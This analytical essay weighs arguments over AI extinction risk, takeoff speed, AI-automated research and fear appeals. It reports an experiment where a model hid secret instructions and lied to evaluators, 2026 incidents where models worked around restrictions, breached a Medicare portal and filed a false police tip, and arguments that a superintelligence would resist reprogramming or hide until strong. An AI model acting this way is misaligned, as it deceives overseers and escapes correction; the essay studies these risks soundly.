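In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined an intelligent system as a machine for maximising a reward, then treated the dangers of that design as dangers of AI in general. He preferred an account in which intelligence develops through open-ended interaction with a complicated world and goals change along the way.

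A modern language model first learns to predict text, and much of its later training adjusts particular responses. MIRI says that such training does more to encourage "local behaviors" than to produce a consistent agent devoted to one objective. This fits awkwardly with the expectation that the result will pursue some other objective as consistently as the chess engine Stockfish pursues winning. MIRI's best answer is that the training method hardly matters, because any system that reliably completes long tasks must behave as if it had goals.

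That answer does show that agents can pursue a goal throughout a task. By late 2026, it was common for an agent to spend eight hours fixing a fault in a program, work around every difficulty and then stop. Such an agent is pursuing a goal, but it has no evident goal beyond the task. The extinction argument requires a system with goals that outlast any one task and have no natural limit. Developers may well build such systems, for instance by asking one to run a company for a decade, but persistence on short tasks does not guarantee that they will. Goertzel's own alternative is not obviously safer, because a system whose goals change in open-ended ways might develop dangerous ones that nobody could have predicted.

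### Why the goals might be the wrong ones

MIRI divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right goal. People care about so many things that any short list will leave some out, and a powerful system might sacrifice the missing ones to achieve the rest. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers this the more fundamental problem because current methods act only on behaviour that developers can observe.

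The argument's main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people pass on their genes, but it did not give them a desire to pass on as many genes as possible. It gave them other desires, such as a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to similarly give a system substitutes for what its developers wanted, and expects these to stop matching the intended goals once the system is intelligent enough to find new ways to satisfy them. Models already tend to flatter users when they are trained to produce answers that human raters like.

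Unlike natural selection, developers can examine a system, test it in thousands of situations and retrain it when it misbehaves. MIRI replies that testing shows how a system behaves when it has no real chance to take over, and that a system with bad goals could behave well until it had one. Anthropic demonstrated part of this in 2024 by giving a model secret instructions during training. The model kept them secret during evaluations and worked out, not very competently, when to lie so that the evaluators would release it. This was evidence that a model can hide an aim from its makers, but not that ordinary training produces hidden aims, since the researchers had put this one there on purpose. Whether humanity would get only one attempt also depends on how far lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

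Goertzel also complained that people who worry about AI argue that something is possible and then talk as though they had shown it to be likely. This complaint applies most to this step of the argument. MIRI says that most possible goals would be very bad for people, and compares the situation to a lottery in which most tickets lose. It rightly adds that not knowing the outcome does not make the odds fifty-fifty. But the comparison would justify pessimism only if developers chose goals blindly. Developers train models on human writing and correct them with human judgements, which must make some goals much more likely than others, though nobody knows whether this is enough to avoid the bad ones. MIRI has shown that wrong goals are a serious possibility. Its claim that they are "very likely" rests on a judgement about the quality of present methods, which other specialists judge differently.

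### Why wrong goals could be lethal

MIRI gives three reasons why a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill people, even if it bore them no malice. It could use the matter and energy on which human life depends. It would have a motive to remove people as rivals, if only because they might build a second superintelligence with other goals. Even if it did not see people as a threat, it might build machinery so fast that waste heat and pollution made the planet uninhabitable within months.

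MIRI suggests that a superintelligence would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, and so do almost two hundred years of thinking every week. It expects a conflict with humanity to end like one between a modern army and an army from the eleventh century.

Some economists' reasoning suggests that people might survive by being useful. Under the law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse. MIRI replies that the law fails when the stronger side would gain more by taking from the weaker side, and notes that after the invention of the car people stopped "trading" with horses and turned the surplus ones into glue. This is a good answer to the economic argument, but the example is less bleak than MIRI intends, because horses are not extinct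 and people kept many of them out of affection or for sport. A superintelligence with even a slight concern for people could keep them alive using a tiny share of its resources. Those people would have lost control of their future, which may itself be an existential catastrophe, but that differs from everyone dying.

On 23 November, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, beginning with *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025 that Alexander had co-written. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI waits until alignment appears to be solved, and cures most diseases and ends poverty. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become an impediment. Pinker points out that *AI 2027* had named 2027 as the single most likely year, and that 2027 was only six weeks away. That is a little unfair, because the killing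 in the passage he quotes happens three years later, and he acknowledges that the forecasters' median dates were further off. Still, a detailed story can seem more probable than it is, because each added detail makes it less likely even when it makes it more vivid.

Pinker's more substantial point, as Robbins reports the exchange, is that the machine's reliance on chips that people make and electricity that people generate is insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander replies that people will hand over the power to the machine. Both can be right at different times. A system that needs human engineers to maintain its power supply has a strong reason to keep them alive until robots can mine, manufacture and repair without human help. That could take years longer than building the superintelligence. But companies have commercial reasons to automate those jobs, so this protection could disappear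 without any plot by an AI. MIRI adds that a capable system with hostile aims would make itself "indispensable or undetectable" and wait.

The two men also argued about machine suffering. According to Robbins, Pinker called concern for it "depraved", while Alexander cited a "pain vector" inside a model and compared sceptics to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic. This dispute doesn't affect how dangerous AI is, because a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything.

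### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 some evidence relevant to this debate came from real systems. An OpenAI agent breached an online portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that one of these cases occurred in July, when a small Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* disclosed that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable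 models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

Korman (2026) argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the Medicare breach proved the real danger is mundane, and that the laboratories' preoccupation with a coming "machine god" was making it worse. There is a good case for the first claim. Software with too much access and too little supervision has caused trouble for decades, and known remedies such as limiting permissions and keeping logs would help here too. Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that a model was trying to gain power or had plans that outlasted its task.

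But the mundane reading and the alarming one can both be true. The models that Anthropic described treated a restriction as an obstacle, which is what MIRI predicts of systems that pursue objectives persistently. The incidents therefore support the second step of the extinction argument, and they give some support to the third, since no developer intended the behaviour. They do not support the fourth, because a system that goes where it shouldn't on a website is still very far from being able to defeat humanity. People disagree about whether the same habit would become lethal as systems grow more capable.

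The incidents also don't show how often such failures happen. Companies chose which ones to publish, and no one can calculate a rate without the total number of runs. A few failures in ten thousand runs would be worrying in a different way from a few in ten million. OpenAI's pause is probably the most informative of these events, because it involved the company's strongest models and a company doesn't stop its most important work without good reason.

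### How likely is extinction?

Published estimates vary enormously, partly because they answer different questions. Jan Leike gave the widest range in 2023, when he led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation.

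| Who | Estimate | Of what, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Above 90% | Extinction, unless governments intervene aggressively and soon |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | More than 50% | "The existential threat", with no date |
| Jan Leike, August 2023 | 10% to 90% | Extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence, with no date |
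| Scott Alexander, as Pinker reports | 20% to 33% | Extinction by AI, with no date |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Researchers in the 2024 survey | More than half said at least 10% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |

MIRI's figure applies only if governments fail to act. Someone who accepted a figure of 90% but thought there was an even chance that governments would act in time, and that this would remove the danger, should put the overall risk at 45%. The survey's question included disempowerment as well as death. The risk also depends on the period considered, and someone can reject extinction by 2030 while accepting a substantial risk by 2060. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might not exist in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going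 to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about that scenario but granted that AI poses many real risks.

People who think the danger is negligible have less reason to publish a number, so any table like this one probably overrepresents people who are worried. The survey partly corrects for this, since its respondents were not chosen for their known fears. Of them, 72% wanted AI safety research to have more priority.

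People who have the same event in mind still disagree, partly because the argument has four steps whose probabilities multiply. If someone gives each step a 97.5% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, all four together have about a 90% chance. At 60% each, they have about a 13% chance. Two people can therefore both think every step more likely than not and still differ sevenfold in their conclusions. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker making this objection. He complains that people who worry about AI lay out a chain of reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". MIRI answers that many separate routes lead to the same catastrophe and that a superintelligence could try several at once. That would raise the probability of the last step, but it would not make misalignment itself more likely.

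The speed of takeoff accounts for another large part of the disagreement. Some of MIRI's critics on LessWrong share its alarm but expect a few years in which AI is roughly as capable as people and can help with safety research. One estimated that three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. That would turn a 90% risk into 30%, which is roughly the difference between MIRI's estimate and Alexander's. A defender of the essay doubted that three years would change the conclusion. People who agree about takeoff can still disagree about whether safety methods that work on one generation of models will work on the next.

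Temperament and confidence probably also matter. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander recalls that when he was deciding on grants, he asked MIRI what it could offer that better-staffed groups could not, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". He described himself and most people in AI safety as uncertain and confused, which tends to keep estimates away from both 0% and 100%.

Robbins reports that Pinker dismissed Alexander's figure as one of those "moods with decimal points". Pinker is right that nobody has measured the risk. There are no earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, so these numbers are degrees of belief and should not be stated with false precision. But rejecting the number does not make the risk small. A person who refuses to say whether it is 5% or 50% is still uncertain, and Pinker's objection applies equally to an estimate of nearly zero.

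In practice, Pinker and Alexander disagree less than their tone suggests. Robbins notes that both think AI is dangerous, both want regulation, and neither wants a ban now, although Alexander thinks a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours would be necessary if alignment research fails. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt before anyone builds such a system. Alexander accepts much of their argument but puts the risk at about a third of their figure, and his views on immediate policy are closer to Pinker's than to theirs.

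## Whether mistakes could be corrected in time

Engineers make most technologies safe by repairing them after they fail. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the health-software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The error may have harmed patients, but the hospitals kept operating, and people could find the cause and address it.

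People can correct mistakes in AI systems only if a failure leaves them able to respond and they finish responding before a worse failure happens. Someone who expects both conditions to hold for superintelligence can accept MIRI's argument that training will produce unintended goals without being alarmed, because they expect those goals to show up in a weaker system and developers to fix them. Someone who doubts either condition thinks developers must get the goals right before they build the system. Much of the disagreement over whether to fear superintelligence is about how many attempts people will get and how much time they will have between them.

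### Reprogramming and second chances

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, calls the danger from AI an engineering problem in The Technium's *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*. If AI systems make decisions that people regret, he expects people to change the algorithms. He thinks they have decades to do this, because the AI researchers he asked could point to exponential growth in the inputs to AI, such as processors and data, but not in the resulting intelligence. He also doesn't expect a system to stop its makers from changing it, because he cannot see what it would gain by doing so.

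A superintelligent system could gain a good deal by resisting reprogramming, since keeping its current goal would help it achieve that goal, whatever the goal was. This is an example of instrumental convergence, and it applies to almost any goal. Kelly's estimate of the time available for corrections is shaky. He was right that nobody had a way to measure intelligence, but this meant that nobody could say AI was improving slowly either.

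The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, distinguished unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those that they cannot. In 2016 no electric car could travel 600 kilometres on one charge, but drivers could expect that one would, because battery designers only had to continue their existing work. Nobody could capture a live Tyrannosaurus either, but no trend in technology pointed towards the time machine this would require, so it would have been odd to prepare for one. Agar thought that controlling AI was like improving batteries. He expected the solution to come from progress in AI, so delaying that progress would delay the solution.

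Agar argued that Bostrom's thought experiments show people could do little to stop a superintelligence that wanted to exterminate them, but not that anyone is likely to build such a system. He expected people to correct bad goals long before AI became that powerful, because the ability to act on goals comes in degrees. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar called such systems clumsy agents and expected the first AIs with goals of their own to be clumsy too. For example, a machine built to study the causes of cancer might form the goal of causing it, but people would notice when it suddenly recommended tobacco and sunbeds. He therefore expected people to get plenty of "do overs", or chances to correct their mistakes.

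The incidents of 2026 mostly fit this picture, because the models did little damage and the companies were able to respond.

Agar's comparison with batteries is weaker. Anyone can measure a battery's range by driving until the car stops, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a system would still behave well once it had the power to do otherwise. Progress in AI therefore doesn't automatically make it better controlled. Agar also imagined programmers rewriting the "offending lines of code", but a modern neural network has no such lines. Developers retrain it and check whether its behaviour improves, which works only if the bad behaviour appears during the check. Agar's argument holds only if systems with bad aims remain unable to hide them well.

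### Bottlenecks outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor expect factors outside AI to leave time for correcting mistakes. Someone has to invent a method, turn it into a product and persuade organisations to adopt it, and then those organisations have to change how they work. Each step can happen only so fast. Electric dynamos did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit.

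Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will transform the economy over decades. They think this holds however quickly AI methods improve, because both benefits and risks arise mainly when people put a system to use.

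In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated the view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace. For example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. They would like to find ways to speed up drug testing too. That is reasonable, but a bottleneck that delays a benefit may also delay a harm, so removing it can leave less time to notice mistakes.

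The evidence for economic bottlenecks is good, but they only restrain those who have to wait. A hospital must wait for a regulator to approve a new device, but a terrorist with a new virus needs no approval, and neither does a system that copies itself onto other computers. AI laboratories can also use a new model in their own research as soon as it runs, without selling it to anyone. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 followed a failure by a research model inside the company, before any of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could have helped. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, which is a large omission.

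Slow institutions can make matters worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and force people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. If that century of progress took five years, a law that took three years to pass would be sixty years of progress out of date, as if a parliament had drafted today's internet rules in the 1960s. A society could make permanent mistakes this way even if its AI systems did exactly what their makers intended.

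### The off switch and the asteroid

One argument against relying on correcting mistakes later is that a superintelligence could prevent it, so people might be unable to recover from the first serious failure. Russell writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that AI researchers most often reply that people can always switch the machine off. He answers that a superintelligent system will already have thought of this and taken steps to prevent it. He compares relying on the switch to expecting to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares".

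Agar could agree with all of this, since he thinks people will have finished correcting mistakes by then. He and Russell disagree instead about how much people will learn from the last system they can still switch off. Most of the lessons will carry over if that system closely resembles the first one they cannot switch off, but if there is a large jump between the two, good behaviour in the weaker system is poor evidence about the stronger one.

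Pinker has argued that the culture of safety in advanced societies will deal with the serious risks. Russell replies that such a culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out possible failures and preventing them. Engineers don't learn only from accidents, and doing so would be too dangerous when the accidents are bad enough. Even an accident that nearly everyone survives can deprive people of much of a technology's benefit. Russell notes that between 1991 and 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl disaster.

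Russell answers the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He imagines that astronomers find a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence. The latest safe starting date is the date of impact minus the time that preparation takes, so if a defence took 50 years to build, work would have had to begin in 2019, when Russell was writing. A distant danger may therefore need immediate work even when a nearer one with a quick remedy does not.

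This weakens Kelly's argument even if he was right about having decades, because MIRI thinks finding a safe design could take several generations of researchers. The example is flawed, though, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's mass and path, while nobody knows what a superintelligence will look like. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. Early work on AI safety may likewise concern the wrong kind of machine. That risk is a reason to choose early work that would be useful for many designs, but it doesn't give researchers more time.

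### How fast an intelligence explosion could be

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed determines how many chances people get to correct mistakes. That speed depends on two opposing effects. Better AI can do more of the research that improves AI, which makes the next improvement come sooner, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take longer.

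Suppose AI's capability, measured by how much useful research it can do in a month, doubles in 12 months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, the second takes 8.4 months, the third 5.9 and the fourth 4.1. Any number of doublings would then take less than 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months in total. If each doubling instead takes 120% as long as the one before, the total time has no upper limit, and the tenth doubling alone takes more than five years.

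| Doublings | Capability compared with the start | Each takes 70% as long | Each takes equally long | Each takes 120% as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 times | 2.2 years | 3 years | 3.6 years |
| 5 | 32 times | 2.8 years | 5 years | 7.4 years |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 3.2 years | 10 years | 26 years |

No real process could double infinitely many times in 40 months, because it would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments. But it might not reach those limits until late, and on the fast path the last five of the ten doublings take less than six months in total.

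Suppose that developers need six months to notice, understand and repair a dangerous flaw. On the slow path, they can always make at least two repairs before capability doubles again. On the fast path, they have time for two during the first doubling, but from the third doubling onwards, capability doubles before they can finish one, so their newest models would already be more capable than the system they were repairing.

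All the paths look identical for the first year, and people could begin to tell them apart only after measuring how long at least the second doubling took. By then, about 20 of the 40 months on the fast path would have passed.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index of how much of the company's AI development work its own model, Claude, performs. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records made in July 2026. Claude studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people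 supervised. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy.

The rise is striking, but Claude was in effect assessing its own work. Leading 26% of the work also doesn't make research 26% faster. If that part took no time and the remaining tasks took as long as before, research would still take 74% of the original time, limiting it to about 1.35 times its original speed.

So it matters whether AI can do the parts that require judgement. Most recent tests don't show this, because they use tasks that a computer can score against a fixed measure of success. Agents do well on these tasks, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several in which they beat human experts, such as optimising language models at the level of GPT-2 and using weaker models to train stronger ones. But much research has no such score. Researchers also have to choose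 hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question and recognise when an approach has failed.

Some developers have tested these skills by submitting AI-written papers to blind peer review. In 2025, reviewers for a workshop at the AI conference ICLR accepted one of three papers written by a system called AI Scientist. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence because conference reviewers are overstretched and often disagree. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes, so one acceptance is little evidence that a system reliably does good research.

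Kirgis and colleagues therefore looked for open-ended questions whose answers experts could judge in detail. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model credit, and computing power for experiments. The agents completed all the engineering without help. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

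The agents were particularly bad at correcting themselves. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

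The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, have also taken a public position on the question. But older tests showed a similar weakness. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts at AI research tasks under short time limits but did worse under long ones.

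Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call the contrast between these failures and the agents' success on scored tasks a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended work. Such a gap would slow an intelligence explosion, but it might also make mistakes harder to correct. Developers can automatically score many tests of a model's capabilities, but judging whether the model is safe is largely open-ended. AI could therefore speed up capability research, which creates the danger, more than the safety research needed to contain it.

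### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried to measure AI's effect on Anthropic's overall progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

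METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But METR warned that the acceleration might apply only to "well-specified tasks" that a computer can grade. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasons for the 80% figure.

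*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the overall pace would be a large effect. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. AI improves through bigger training runs as well as better methods, so if only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, which is four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

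Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the computing power would not stay the same, because a company with faster researchers has good reason to give them more of it. In Tadepalli's model, the speed of progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. Going 2.5 times as fast then takes about 5.3 times the labour if computing power stays fixed, but only three times if it doubles. Allowing for the extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If Tadepalli is right, a takeoff would depend more on chips and electricity, which take time to obtain and are visible to governments.

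We can't tell from METR's result which path of the worked example AI is on. Two steps along the 70% path would roughly double the pace, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about a half, but so would a single jump followed by steady progress. Only further measurements can distinguish the two, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

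Mistakes already take time to notice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. People also depend on AI to find most faults. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and that people examine only the 50 or so with the highest priority. This may be a sensible use of their time, but they will miss any faults the monitors rank too low.

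### When forecasters expect it

METR's findings changed several forecasts, most of all those of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely moved. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI. They also estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

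They reached these dates in several ways, such as extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement or Anthropic's automation figures. Most of the methods pointed to 2027, and one to mid-2028. But the methods rely on much of the same evidence from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The group's most aggressive model had also given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration the group now inferred from METR's report. A surprise that large is a reason to change a forecast, but it also makes the new one less trustworthy. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) had put measurable progress at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure the group later raised to 75%.

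According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

Mowshowitz adds that there are many sceptics. If they are right and AI cannot replace human researchers until 2040, people would have about 14 years to find and repair faults in weaker systems, compared with about one year if the AI Futures Project is right. Someone who cannot tell which forecast is better should not plan on having 14 years.

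## What fear does to judgement and action

A person who thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year has a strong reason to prepare. Whether that person should also be afraid depends on whether the danger deserves fear and whether fear would help, and one can be true without the other. A hiker who meets a bear is right to be afraid, but will probably be safer staying calm and backing away. A parent who invents a monster to keep a child out of a pond gives the child a useful fear of something that does not exist.

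### When fear fits the danger

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object is as it seems to the person feeling it. Someone who fears a dog sees it as dangerous, so the fear is fitting if the dog is dangerous. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson pointed out that people often confuse whether an emotion is fitting with whether it is good to have. A joke at a funeral may be funny even though it would be cruel to laugh. Similarly, even if Diamandis is right that fear stops people from planning, fear of superintelligence may still be fitting.

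A danger can deserve fear even when it is improbable. A patient with a 5% chance of having cancer may reasonably be afraid, though hardly anyone fears a 5% chance of catching a cold. Extinction would be such a great loss that fear could be reasonable at a probability far below MIRI's 90%. In a world of eight billion people, a 1% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

This reasoning needs a limit, or it would justify terror at any catastrophe anyone can describe. If a stranger threatens to destroy the world unless you hand over your wallet, the threatened harm is enormous, but you have no reason to believe the threat. Superintelligence is different, because companies are trying to build it and many researchers take the danger seriously. Some fear is therefore fitting. The right amount is harder to say, but constant dread would fit only the higher estimates of the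 risk, which depend most on disputed judgements. Someone certain of extinction would have more reason for grief than for fear, since people normally fear what they might still escape.

### How much weight to give bad forecasts

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people should cultivate a fear of what technology might do, because they often learn what they value only by imagining its loss. When forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, he wanted people to give the bad ones more weight, because some mistakes are irreversible and nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence. He allowed leaders to take enormous risks to avert a disaster, but not to make a tolerable life better, so the hope of greater prosperity could not justify risking extinction.

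The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that frightened people focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. He cites an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10, so a chance 99 times as large raised the price by less than half. If people think about extinction in the same way, a 1% risk and a 50% risk will feel much alike, and the feeling will not help them decide how much to give up to reduce either.

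Sunstein also argues that precautions carry risks of their own. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated caused about 1,500 additional road deaths within a year. Delaying AI could also result in deaths, or let a less careful developer take the lead. Jonas's rule gives no clear answer when both courses of action might end in disaster.

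Jonas and Sunstein disagree less than this suggests. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein accepts that when an outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability, people may reasonably choose the policy with the least bad worst case, if they also count the costs and dangers of the policy itself. Superintelligence is a strong candidate for this approach. Jonas gives a good reason to take the worst forecasts seriously before anyone has proved them, but we also have good reason, from Sunstein, not to judge the risk by how afraid we are.

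### Experiments with frightening messages

Most of the evidence on whether fear is useful comes from research on fear appeals, which are messages that stress a danger to change behaviour, such as photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. The psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave an early warning about these appeals in 1953. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defensive reactions they identified: people avoided thinking about the subject, turned against the person giving the warning, or forgot and belittled the threat.

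In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model of when each kind of reaction occurs. People first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think they have a workable response, they try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by denying the threat or resenting the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* calls the model one of the most widely applied in the field.

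In *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues tested this model and several others by pooling results from 248 samples in 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in total. Every study was an experiment comparing people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one, a neutral one or none. The outcome was a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

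Frightening messages had a modest average effect of 0.29 standard deviations in the direction they recommended. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw one would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group, instead of 50%. The messages worked about twice as well when they included an efficacy statement, an assurance that the recommended response works or that people can carry it out.

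Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined these two assurances separately, using 158 comparisons and 19,736 participants. Fear appeals were more effective when they said that the recommended response works, but telling people that they were capable of carrying it out made no clear difference. The two meta-analyses share many studies and one author, so their agreement on the average effect is not independent confirmation.

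| Messages | Average effect, in standard deviations | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Recommending a single action | 0.43 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
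| Saying that the response works | 0.35 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Not mentioning whether it works | 0.18 | Bigsby and Albarracín |

The results support only a weaker version of Witte's model. Messages that offered no workable response had less effect on average, but they did not backfire. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening neither helped nor harmed, although this finding rests on only 21 samples. If this holds for AI, a writer who has already described the danger gains little by adding more frightening details.

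Averages can hide cases where fear appeals fail, however. In one experiment with messages urging people to seek help for bulimia, the effect was 1.40 with an efficacy statement and −0.60 without one. Witte's model predicts this reversal, but each comparison involved only 22 people. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study in which pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Changes in attitude may also lead to little action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

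### From vaccination to superintelligence

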